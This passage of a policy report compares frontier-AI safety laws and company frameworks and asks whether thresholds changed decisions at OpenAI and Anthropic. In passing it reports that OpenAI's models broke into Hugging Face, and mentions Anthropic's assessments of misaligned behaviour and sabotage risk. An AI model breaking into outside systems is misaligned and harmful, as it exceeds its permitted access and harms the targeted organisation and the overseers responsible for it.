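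Those minimum requirements would probably determine whether developers had to make forecasts or leave a safety margin. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it was still in committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

| Rule | Present tests | Forecasts | Safety margin | Open-weight models |
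|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Required | When the developer will reach the next level of risk | Required, but with no set size | Covered if they pose systemic risk |
| SB 53 | Assessment against the developer's own thresholds | None required | None required | Covered if the developer is large enough |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Similar to California, with audits in Illinois | No dated forecast in the shared core | No set margin in the shared core | Covered if the developer is large enough |
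| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Assessment against published thresholds | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | Coverage would depend on computing power, revenue and spending |

The revenue limits are more likely to exempt developers of open-weight models than developers of hosted ones. A company that gives its model away may earn little from it, and can stay below $500 million in revenue even if millions of people use the model. SB 53 places some duties on smaller developers of very large models, but doesn't require them to publish a framework. The FRONTIER Act also has a spending test, which could cover some companies that a revenue test would miss.

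### Whether the rules changed decisions

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model on 7 August, the day it announced that it couldn't rule out that level. On 18 August the work was still paused, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning (training by reward) run was on hold. OpenAI later designated Astra Critical and prepared stronger safeguards for its release.

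OpenAI had another reason to pause besides the framework. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both that incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI might have paused without any framework, but the timing suggests that the threshold had some effect, at least on when the company stopped work on Astra itself.

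OpenAI's rules were also unfinished. In 2025, the company expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was still rewriting it in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

Anthropic's requirement to rule out that a model had reached a threshold led to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. It had a smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when it changed what Anthropic disclosed but didn't affect whether it released the model. The policy at the time required a written case about the risks of misaligned behaviour for any model able to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't, but admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its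 assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had earlier promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Sceptics can reasonably see this as evidence that companies loosen their rules when those rules are about to become burdensome. Anthropic says a rival's weaker safeguards had not yet made its promise harmful, so it made the change in anticipation of that situation. Either way, a promise the company can withdraw gives outsiders limited assurance about irreversible decisions.

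The laws are newer than the company frameworks, and their most visible effect so far has been on documentation. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European code. In it, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

The best available case for open weights is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI ran the fine-tuning tests that its framework mentions for open-weight models. It had adopted that framework less than four months earlier, and it might have run the tests without it. The fine-tuned model stayed below the framework's High threshold, so we don't know whether a worse result would have stopped the release.
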